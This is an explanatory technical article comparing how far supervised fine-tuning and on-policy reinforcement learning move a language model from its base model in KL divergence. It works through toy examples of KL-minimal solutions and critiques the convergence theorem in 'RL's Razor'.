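# Why on-policy training stays closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning: KL distance and KL-minimal solutions

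## What do "on-policy", "supervised fine-tuning" and "KL distance" mean?

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of existing text. Later stages train it on something narrower, such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems or calling software tools. There are two broad ways to do this later training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers from another source. In on-policy training, of which reinforcement learning is the best-known kind, the model produces its own answers and learns from feedback on them. Either can teach the new task, but they may differ in how much else they change about the model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number for how far apart two probability distributions are.

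The base model, written $\pi_0$, is the model before the training under discussion begins. It may already have been fine-tuned. For example, most experiments in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) start from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model that can follow instructions.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model does not store one answer per prompt. Given a prompt $x$ and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token, appends it and repeats until the model emits an end marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the steps:

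$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a language model gives the first token probability 0.5 and the second token, given the first, probability 0.2, the pair has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Longer strings get their probabilities the same way, so the model is a distribution over all finite strings. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines it this way. Reinforcement learning calls a distribution over actions a "policy", which is where "on-policy" comes from.

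Accuracy describes a model much more coarsely than its output distribution does. Two models can both solve every problem in a test and still be very far apart in KL distance, for example if one answers in three lines and the other writes a page of working.

### The two losses

SFT takes prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and demonstration answers from some outside source $\pi_\beta$, and minimises cross-entropy:

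$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

In practice, the supervised fine-tuning loss is a sum over tokens. At each position, the training code gives the model the demonstration so far and adds minus the log of the probability the model gave to the demonstration's next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the demonstrations the model considered least likely have the most influence on training.

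In these studies, the demonstrations mostly come from a stronger model, not from people. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1 and kept one that reached the right final answer. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write the training answers for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

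Policy-gradient reinforcement learning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where the advantage $A(x,y)$ is the answer's reward measured against the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The policy $\pi$ appears twice here, which looks alarming, but the gradient passes only through the logarithm. Each update treats the sampled answers as fixed data. One step of policy gradient is thus a weighted version of SFT on the model's own answers, after which the changed model produces new ones.

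Two differences remain between SFT and policy gradient. SFT trains on answers from a fixed outside source, while policy gradient trains on answers from the current model. Policy gradient also directly lowers the probability of below-average answers, because they get a negative $A$. SFT lowers the probability of answers it isn't trained on only because probabilities must sum to one.

The two differences usually occur together, but a method can have one without the other. On-policy training with $A=1$ for correct answers and $A=0$ for wrong ones never pushes any answer's probability down. An offline method can lower the probability of wrong answers that another model wrote. Shenfeld and colleagues use these combinations to find out which difference matters.

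### GRPO

Most of the experiments use one policy-gradient method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model produces a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$, often just 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

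If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update, so they can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes produces. GRPO also clips each update to limit how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability.

The original version of GRPO adds an explicit penalty for drifting from a reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues switched that penalty off, so it can't be what kept their GRPO models close to the base model. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and used a variant, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation.

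"On-policy" is a matter of degree. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that policy-gradient methods are derived as on-policy methods but are slightly off-policy in practice, because developers commonly take several gradient steps on one batch before sampling again. Chen and colleagues test a more off-policy method, Self-SFT, in which the base model writes the answers once and is then trained on the correct ones. Those answers start out on-policy but become less so as the model changes, so Self-SFT counts as off-policy in this report.

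On-policy training doesn't require a reward either. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) study self-distillation fine-tuning. The model writes an answer, then learns to match, token by token, the predictions of a copy of itself that has a demonstration in its prompt.

### KL divergence

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over answers,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

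To compute the KL distance, we sample answers from $p$, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under $p$ than under $q$, and average. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The KL distance is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. Then

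$$D(\pi\|\pi_0)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

$$D(\pi_0\|\pi)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

The two directions of KL distance give different numbers for the same pair of models, and the gap grows quickly as training makes B less likely. When the trained model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01, the two distances are 0.64 and 1.61. If training removes B altogether, the first is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ and the second is infinite.

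The two distances differ because they average over different models' answers. $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$ averages over the base model's answers, half of which are B, so it grows without bound as training drives the probability of B to zero. $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$ averages over the trained model's answers, so it becomes large only when the trained model often gives answers that the base model almost never gave. It stays small here because the base model already answered A half the time.

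KL divergence is not a true distance, because it generally changes when the two distributions are swapped and does not obey the triangle inequality. Lambert calls "KL distance" a colloquial term for this reason. The term is harmless as long as the writer states the direction.

**From answers to tokens.** Since an answer's probability is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the KL divergence of whole answers splits into next-token terms:

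$$D(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In a longer version of the example, the answer ends after B, but after A there is one more choice, which the base model splits 0.5/0.5 and the trained model splits 0.8/0.2. This second choice has a divergence of 0.19, but the trained model reaches it only 90% of the time, so it adds 0.17 to the 0.37 from the first choice. The total is 0.54, the same as a direct calculation over the three complete answers.

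Longer answers have more terms to add up, so per-answer and per-token KL figures are not comparable. The openings $y_{<t}$ must be sampled from the first distribution in the formula, because the formula weights each opening by its probability under that distribution.

Researchers estimate KL distance from samples because they can't sum over infinitely many strings. The simplest method draws answers from the first distribution and averages the log-ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL distance never is. In the two-answer example, a single draw of B gives $\ln 0.2\approx -1.6$. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) popularised lower-variance alternatives, and *DeepSeekMath* uses one that is never negative.

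Amini and colleagues propose computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in each sampled answer. This adds little computation because the models already output those distributions. They tested the options on a small GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the plain method gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and theirs gave the same value with a standard deviation of 0.11. The never-negative estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because it became unstable on negative reviews that were still likely under the base model but had become very unlikely under the trained model. This variation between estimators is enough reason to treat small differences between published KL figures with some suspicion.

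A KL estimate also depends on whose answers it is computed from. According to the documentation for one common estimator, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result estimates neither direction of KL if the tokens come from any source other than the first distribution. Scoring both models on a stronger model's demonstrations, for example, does not estimate the KL divergence between them.

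KL distance is defined here for a single prompt, and studies report an average over many. Shenfeld and colleagues average over prompts from the new task. Averaging over prompts from the old tasks would be difficult because a general-purpose model's old tasks have no clear boundary, even though those are the tasks it could forget. So when they report that a model stayed close to its base, they mean on prompts from the new task, such as chemistry questions if it was learning chemistry. Whether it also stayed close on other prompts has to be tested separately.

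### "Forward" and "reverse"

The literature uses the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" for the two directions in two incompatible ways. Shenfeld and colleagues measure both against the base model, calling $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$ forward KL and $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$ reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) follows the same convention with its reference model. Chen and colleagues measure against a target, the ideal policy that training aims at, and say that SFT minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also measures against a target, in its case a teacher model. Lambert's book uses both conventions in a single chapter.

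In all these usages, "forward" KL puts the fixed distribution first and "reverse" KL puts the model being trained first. The usages differ in which distribution is fixed, so the terms below always specify it.

| Term | Formula | Average over answers from | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL from the base | $D(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ | the base model | the measure of drift in Shenfeld and colleagues |
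| Reverse KL from the base | $D(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ | the trained model | the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning |
| Forward KL to the target | $D(\text{target}\Vert\pi)$ | the target | the SFT loss, up to a constant |
| Reverse KL to the target | $D(\pi\Vert\text{target})$ | the trained model | reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as Chen and colleagues analyse it |

SFT minimises the forward KL to the target, which is different from the forward KL from the base model, the measure of how far training moved the model. If the target is far from the base model, making the first small makes the second large. The fact that SFT minimises a forward KL therefore does not imply that it stays closest to the base model.

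### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. When the loss is severe, the usual name is catastrophic forgetting. To measure it, researchers pick benchmarks unrelated to the new task and run them before and after training. Chen and colleagues take the average drop in accuracy over $M$ such tasks:

$$\Delta_d=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\text{Acc}_j(\pi_0)-\text{Acc}_j(\pi)\big]$$

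Shenfeld and colleagues test their language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (writing code). Joshi and colleagues combine the two groups' choices into nine categories, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests.

An average like this can hide large changes in individual categories. A model that loses 9 points in one of nine categories and none in the others shows a drop of only 1 point, and a gain in one category can offset a loss in another. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that a falling score may mix a real loss of ability with a superficial one, as when the model still gives the right answer but in the new task's format.

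Comparing how much models forget is also of little use unless they have improved about equally on the new task. As Joshi and colleagues observe, a learning rate of zero prevents all forgetting, but the model learns nothing.

In 2025 Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left models closer to their base in KL than SFT did, with less forgetting. Chen and colleagues found the same difference in forgetting across Llama and Qwen models. Joshi and colleagues now dispute that SFT necessarily causes more forgetting, but the 2025 result prompted the question of why a model that learns from its own answers would stay close to its base.

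## When many answers are correct, which solution lies closest to the base model?

A language model's answer is the whole text it writes, so even a problem with one right result has many correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues graded mathematics and chemistry answers by comparing only the final result with the reference. Many different policies can therefore reach 100% accuracy, and some lie much farther from the base model than others.

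Suppose a prompt asks for the roots of a quadratic equation, and the base model has only four possible answers. Answer A factorises the equation, B uses the quadratic formula, C completes the square, and W contains a sign error. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40, so it is right 60% of the time. Training should make it right every time, and it can do so by dividing all the probability among A, B and C in any proportions.

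### The nearest policy that is always correct

Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $\pi_0(S)$ the total probability the base model gives them, here 0.60. For any correct answer $y$,

$$\pi_0(y)=\pi_0(S)\,\pi_0(y\mid S)$$

where $\pi_0(y\mid S)$ is the probability of $y$ among the correct answers alone. For A this is 0.40 = 0.60 × 0.667.

Now let $q$ be any policy that is always correct. All its samples lie in $S$, so the factorisation applies to every one of them, and the reverse KL from the base becomes

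$$D(q\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(S)\,\pi_0(y\mid S)}\right]=D\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log\pi_0(S)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The term before it is never negative and is zero only if $q$ equals $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$. So the nearest solution is the base model restricted to its correct answers, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. This is the KL-minimal solution, and its distance from the base model is $-\log\pi_0(S)$.

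| Policy | A | B | C | $D(q\Vert\pi_0)$, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model restricted to correct answers | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.51 |
| Equal use of the three | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.84 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

Using A, B and C equally moves probability from A to C with no gain in accuracy, which adds 0.33 nats to the unavoidable 0.51. Always giving A is even farther from the base model, although A is its most probable correct answer, because this leaves no probability on B and C.

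The unavoidable part of the KL distance depends only on how often the base model is already right. It is 0.69 nats if the base model succeeds half the time, 2.30 if it succeeds 10% of the time and 4.61 at 1%. If the total probability of the correct answers is fixed, their number and length don't matter.

When KL distance is averaged over prompts, a few prompts that the base model almost never solves can account for most of the minimum distance to a perfect policy. If the base model solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, the nearest solutions are 0.11 and 6.91 nats away, an average of 3.51. If it solved both 45% of the time, the average would be only 0.80 nats.

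### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling can draw from the KL-minimal solution without any training. It samples answers from the base model, discards wrong ones, and stops at the first correct one. In the example, it accepts A on the first draw with probability 0.40, on the second with probability 0.40 × 0.40 (a rejection, then A), and so on. The series sums to 0.40/0.60, or 0.667, which is A's share in the KL-minimal solution. The same calculation gives the shares of B and C. Shenfeld and colleagues use the equivalence between rejection sampling and the KL-minimal solution as the first step in their theory of policy gradient.

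On average, rejection sampling takes $1/\pi_0(S)$ draws to get each correct answer, which is 1.67 in the example. The logarithm of that number is the KL distance from the base model to the nearest solution. If the nearest solution is 4.61 nats away, the base model takes about a hundred attempts per correct answer.

The underlying mathematics is much older than language models. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied the member of a convex set of distributions that has the smallest KL divergence from a given distribution, and called it the I-projection. The always-correct policies form a convex set, since a mixture of two of them is also always correct, and convexity guarantees that there is only one nearest member. Csiszar also showed that KL divergence behaves in some ways like a squared distance. For constraints like this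 one, it obeys an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem:

$$D(q\|\pi_0)=D(q\|q^*)+D(q^*\|\pi_0)$$

where $q^*$ is the projection. For equal use of the three answers, this reads 0.84 = 0.33 + 0.51.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) brought the idea to language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They looked for the distribution closest to a pretrained model among those that meet stated requirements. Some requirements applied to each text, such as being about sports, and others to the whole collection, such as half the texts mentioning a female character. If every requirement applies to each text, the solution is the filtered base model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, proposed training models to match this filtered model on problems with checkable answers, because it is always correct and keeps the base model's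 variety of solutions.

### Where supervised fine-tuning ends up

Since the SFT loss is the forward KL to the target plus a constant, as Chen and colleagues note, it is lowest when the model matches its target. With enough data and a flexible enough model, SFT converges to the distribution that produced the demonstrations, wherever that happens to be. Writing $\pi_\beta$ for the source of the demonstrations, as before, the distance from the base model is then

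$$D(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[-\log\pi_0(y)\big]-H(\pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the average surprisal of the demonstrations, which is high if they are improbable under the base model. The second is their entropy, which is high if they vary a lot.

If a teacher always completes the square, its answers have a surprisal of 3.00 and an entropy of zero, so the trained model ends 3.00 nats from the base model. If a teacher uses the three methods equally, the surprisal is 1.94 and the entropy is 1.10, which gives the 0.84 in the table. This distance has no upper limit. If the base model gave completing the square a probability of one in a million, the model trained on the first teacher would end 13.8 nats away, with the same perfect accuracy. This is why Shenfeld and colleagues say SFT can converge arbitrarily far from the base model.

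Choosing the least surprising demonstrations doesn't minimise the distance, though, because the distance is the average surprisal minus the dataset's entropy. A dataset that contains only A has an average surprisal of 0.92, the lowest possible for a correct dataset, but its entropy is zero, so its distance is also 0.92. The base model's own correct answers have a higher average surprisal, 1.33, but their entropy is 0.82, which brings the distance down to 0.51.

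Real demonstrations run to hundreds of tokens, so the possible distances are much larger. If the base model gives each token of a 300-token demonstration a probability of 0.8, the demonstration has a surprisal of 67 nats. A dataset with one answer per prompt, like the one Shenfeld and colleagues used for mathematics, has zero entropy on each prompt, so a model that memorised this demonstration would be the full 67 nats from the base model on that prompt. They trained for only one or two passes through the data, which is normally too few for complete memorisation, so this is a limiting case and not an estimate for their experiments.

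SFT can also target the correct solution closest to the base model. If the demonstrations are the base model's own answers with the wrong ones removed, their distribution is the KL-minimal solution. Kruszewski and colleagues make this point about rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and Self-SFT, which Chen and colleagues tested, works the same way. A network trained on these answers may still not reach that target.

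### Tasks with only one solution

If exactly one text is correct, the only policy that is always correct gives that text a probability of 1. Its distance from the base model is $-\log\pi_0(y)$, and every training method that reaches perfect accuracy must end at this policy. A multiple-choice question is like this if the model may output only a letter. If the model may write out its reasoning first, the same question has a vast number of solutions.

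A graded reward can also leave only one optimal policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that if one answer scores higher than all others, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives that answer. Suppose the reward in the example includes a small bonus for brevity, and A is the shortest correct answer. "Always A" is then the only optimal policy, at 0.92 nats from the base model, and the closer mixture, at 0.51 nats, is slightly suboptimal. The argument about nearby solutions therefore applies best to rewards of 0 or 1, where all correct answers tie.

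### The other direction of KL

So far we have measured distance from the base with the reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues mainly report the forward KL, $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which is infinite for any policy that never gives W. It is therefore infinite for both the KL-minimal solution and "always C", and doesn't show which is closer to the base.

Allowing a small error rate $\varepsilon$ makes the comparison possible again. With a single wrong answer, the distance splits into

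$$D(\pi_0\|\pi)=\pi_0(S)\,D\big(\pi_0(\cdot|S)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|S)\big)+\pi_0(S)\log\frac{\pi_0(S)}{1-\varepsilon}+\big(1-\pi_0(S)\big)\log\frac{1-\pi_0(S)}{\varepsilon}$$

Only the first term depends on how the policy divides its probability among the correct answers, and it is zero when the proportions match the base model's. So at every error rate above zero, minimizing KL in this direction gives the same proportions as minimizing it in the other, and the policy approaches the same solution as the error rate shrinks.

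The size of $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$, however, depends strongly on the error rate. For a policy that keeps the base model's proportions, it is 0.56 nats at a 5% error rate, 1.18 at 1% and 2.09 at 0.1%. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.92 nats, while switching to equal use of the three correct answers adds only 0.16. A difference in $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$ between two trained models may therefore mostly reflect how thoroughly training removed wrong answers, rather than which correct ones it favoured. Comparing models at equal accuracy helps, though measured accuracy may not distinguish an error probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

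The same problem affects *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.), which defines the ideal training labels for its digit-parity experiment as the distribution $q$ that minimises $D(\pi_0\|q)$ at perfect accuracy. If the base model gives any probability to a wrong label, this divergence is infinite for every perfectly accurate $q$, so there is no unique minimiser. The definition works if we instead minimise at a small error rate and let that rate shrink to zero. The result is again the base model restricted to correct labels.

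### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit penalty for leaving the base model. The objective is then to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how much reward one nat of distance costs. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the subscript in $\pi_\beta$.) To find the best policy, define

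$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi_0(y)=\log\pi^*(y)-r(y)/\beta+\log Z$. Substituting this into the penalty, the reward terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term is a constant, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. On this view, rejection sampling and penalised reinforcement learning do the same kind of inference, the first by filtering samples as they are drawn and the second by training a network to approximate the posterior.

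For a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The base model's odds in the example are 1.5 to 1. At $\beta=0.5$ the odds become about 11 to 1, or 92% correct, and at $\beta=0.2$ about 223 to 1, or 99.55% correct. All the correct answers get the same multiplier, so A, B and C stay in the ratio 8:3:1. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the probability of W also goes to zero and the optimal policy converges to the KL-minimal solution. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this limit, and Dymetman extends the proof to a stronger form of convergence.

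The reverse KL from the base is 0.26 nats at 92% accuracy and 0.48 at 99.55%, and it approaches $-\log\pi_0(S) = 0.51$ as accuracy approaches 100%. Almost half of the distance comes from the last 8 percentage points of accuracy. A reinforcement-learning model can therefore look closer to its base than $-\log\pi_0(S)$ only because it still makes mistakes.

A program may apply a different KL penalty from the one in the formula. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examined programs that differentiate the never-negative KL estimator directly, as several open-source projects do. For a single choice among answers, this gives the gradient of $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$ instead of the intended $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$. The optimum changes to $\beta\,\pi_0(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, this policy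 is 85% correct at $\beta=0.5$ and 93% at $\beta=0.2$, noticeably less accurate than the intended one, but it keeps the 8:3:1 ratio. When the estimator is applied token by token to answers made of many tokens, the resulting gradient is not that of either divergence between whole answers.

A small $\beta$ also weakens the pull towards the nearest solution. Between two always-correct policies, the difference in $J$ is $\beta$ times the difference in distance. At $\beta=0.01$, the nearest solution scores 0.003 higher than equal use, and a third of a percentage point of accuracy would outweigh that. Dymetman argues that this matters when a network can't represent the exact optimum and training has to reach a different policy. Suppose the only available policies are one that is 95% correct in the base model's proportions and one that gives A 99% of the time and W otherwise. The first scores higher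 if $\beta$ is above about 0.076. Below that, the second scores higher, even though it never gives B or C.

At $\beta=0$, the objective rewards all correct answers equally. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the expected reward then depends only on the total probability of correct answers. All four policies in the table therefore score exactly 1. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their GRPO models with $\beta=0$. If those models end up near the first row of the table rather than the last, the cause must be the path that training takes from the base model.

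## Does training on a model's own samples lead to the closest solution?

Before a single training step on the quadratic-equation prompt, the base model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 to the correct answers A, B and C, and 0.40 to the wrong answer W. We assume each answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

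If the SFT dataset contains C, one gradient step raises C's logit by 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, times the learning rate. It also lowers every other logit by that answer's own probability. A policy-gradient step changes the logit of answer $y$, on average, by

$$\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-J\big)$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward (1 or 0) and $J$ is the current success rate, here 0.60.

| Push on the logit of | A | B | C | W |
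|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on one demonstration of C | −0.40 | −0.15 | +0.95 | −0.40 |
| Policy gradient, on average | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.24 |

On average, SFT pushes C's logit almost fifty times as hard as policy gradient does, entirely because of how often C turns up. When policy gradient samples C and uses the raw reward, it pushes C's logit by 0.95, the same as SFT. But the model writes C only once in twenty answers, and C's logit falls slightly each time it writes A or B instead, so the average push is only 0.02.

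With a learning rate of 1, the policy-gradient step raises the success rate from 60% to 68.4% and moves the model 0.016 nats from the base, measured as $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$. No policy with that success rate can be closer to the base than 0.015 nats. The SFT step moves the model more than five times as far, 0.090 nats, but raises the success rate to only 66.3%, partly because it lowers the correct answer A as much as the wrong answer W.

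So the first policy gradient step moves the model almost as little in KL as any step could for the same gain in reward. It is harder to tell whether thousands of such steps lead to the solution closest to the base model.

### The convergence theorem

Shenfeld and colleagues state a theorem according to which they do. They treat policy gradient as two operations that alternate.

The first operation filters. It takes the current policy $\pi_t$ and keeps only the correct answers, which gives the always-correct distribution nearest to $\pi_t$:

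$$q_t=\arg\min_{q\in P^*} D(q\,\|\,\pi_t)=\pi_t(\cdot\mid S)$$

Here $P^*$ is the set of all always-correct distributions. The network may be unable to represent $q_t$, so the second operation looks for the best fit within the set $\Pi$ of policies it can represent:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$$

This second operation is ordinary SFT with $q_t$ as the teacher, and its gradient matches the policy gradient up to a scale factor. SFT on answers from $q_0$ pushes each logit by $q_0(y)-\pi_0(y)$, which is 0.267 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.033 for C and −0.40 for W. Multiplying these by the success rate, 0.60, gives the policy-gradient row of the table. Policy gradient is thus SFT with the model's own filtered output as the teacher, and this teacher changes after every step.

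The theorem's conclusion is that the alternation converges to

$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi} D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

the always-correct representable policy closest to the base model. For this last part Shenfeld and colleagues give a short argument that relies on published theory of expectation–maximisation (EM), a statistical method from the 1970s that alternates between the same two kinds of projection.

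The conclusion is right in the simplest case, where the network can represent any distribution over the four answers and the fit is exact. The first round then produces the filtered base model, and filtering again changes nothing, so the process stops there, 0.51 nats from the base. This requires the model to sample many answers, discard the wrong ones and train on the rest until it reproduces them perfectly. Policy gradient, however, takes only one small step towards the filtered distribution before filtering again.

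### What the theorem needs

The detailed version of the theorem, in the appendix of Shenfeld and colleagues, assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a set $\Pi$ of policies that forms an exponential family with full support. In an exponential family, we get every policy from one fixed distribution by multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{\theta\cdot f(y)}$ and rescaling, where $f(y)$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ holds the adjustable parameters. Full support means that every policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. $\Pi$ must also contain an always-correct policy, and either each fit must be exact or the errors of all the fits must add up to a finite total.

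Two of these conditions contradict each other. A policy that gives every answer some probability gives some to W, so it can't always be correct. This is easy to fix by adding the family's limiting cases, such as the policy approached as W's probability goes to zero.

A more serious problem appears when answers share parameters, as they do in any neural network. Suppose W is the factorising method with one sign error, so that it resembles A. The network has a single parameter $\theta$, which adds $5\theta$ to A's logit and $4\theta$ to W's but doesn't change B's or C's. As $\theta$ increases without limit, the model approaches "always A", which is 0.92 nats from the base. As $\theta$ decreases without limit, the probabilities of A and W go to zero, leaving B and C in the ratio 3:1, which is 1.61 nats from the base. The theorem predicts that training will lead to the nearer solution, "always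 A".

The exact procedure goes to the farther one. In an exponential family, the best fit is the policy whose average feature value equals the teacher's. The feature here is 5 for A, 4 for W and 0 for the others, so its average is 3.6 under the base model and 3.33 under the filtered base model. The fit must lower $\theta$ to match the smaller average. This reduces A's share of the correct answers, so the next fit lowers $\theta$ again, and the cycle continues indefinitely. Small policy-gradient steps move in the same direction. EM theory ensures steady progress towards some always-correct policy here, but not necessarily the nearest one.

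The allowance for inexact fits doesn't work either, because a finite total error puts no useful limit on the first step. Suppose the first fit gives A, B and C 0.30 each and W 0.10, and every later fit is exact. The first error is 0.38 nats and the others are zero, so the total is finite. The second round then removes W, and the process stops with the three methods used equally, 0.84 nats from the base instead of 0.51. Once a step has changed the proportions among the correct answers, later steps don't restore them, because each new teacher is a filtered copy of the current model and the base model is used only as the starting point.

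Ordinary policy gradient does not meet even this condition. Before any training, the divergence from the filtered base model to the current policy is 0.51 nats, and an exact fit would bring it to zero. One step with a learning rate of 1 leaves 0.38, and one with a learning rate of 0.01 leaves 0.509. Late in training, the error of each fit is about equal to the policy's error rate. In the four-answer example, that rate eventually shrinks like $1/(2t)$ after $t$ steps at a learning rate of 1, so the sum of the fitting errors grows without limit. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives a guarantee of the same order for softmax policies in general. It bounds the number of steps needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ by a constant times $1/\varepsilon$, and the constant can be enormous.

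Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks do not in general form an exponential family, so training may miss the exact minimum. They present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency. That tendency does appear in the first step above. The result of a whole run depends on how the small errors accumulate, and in ordinary policy gradient they are all in the same direction.

### Ordinary policy gradient favours the likeliest correct answer

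The formula $\pi(y)(R(y)-J)$ gives A a push of 0.16 and B a push of 0.06, although both are correct. A's lead over B therefore grows. In continuous time, with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=(1-J)\,\big(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\big)$$

This is positive whenever A is ahead and the model still makes mistakes. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for a model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only their weights. The weights of policies that earn less than the maximum reward go to zero. If two policies both earn the maximum, the ratio of the initially larger weight to the smaller one strictly increases. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* gives the corresponding result for GRPO, where the expected growth in the log-ratio of two correct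 answers is proportional to the difference between their probabilities.

A growing ratio could still level off. Barzdukas and colleagues do not determine the final proportions, but their change of variables is enough to find them when each answer has its own logit and the reward is 0 or 1.

Define $v(y)=1/e^{\text{logit}(y)}$, which is large for unlikely answers and small for likely ones. If $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentiated logits, then $\pi(y)=1/(v(y)Z)$, and the policy-gradient push becomes

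$$\frac{dv(y)}{dt}=-v(y)\,\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-J\big)=-\frac{R(y)-J}{Z}$$

The answer's own probability has cancelled out. Every correct answer has the same reward, so every correct answer's $v$ falls at the same speed.

If each logit starts as the logarithm of the base probability, $v$ starts at 2.5 for A, 6.67 for B and 20 for C. All three fall by the same amount, so B stays 4.17 above A, C stays 17.5 above A, and A gets near zero first.

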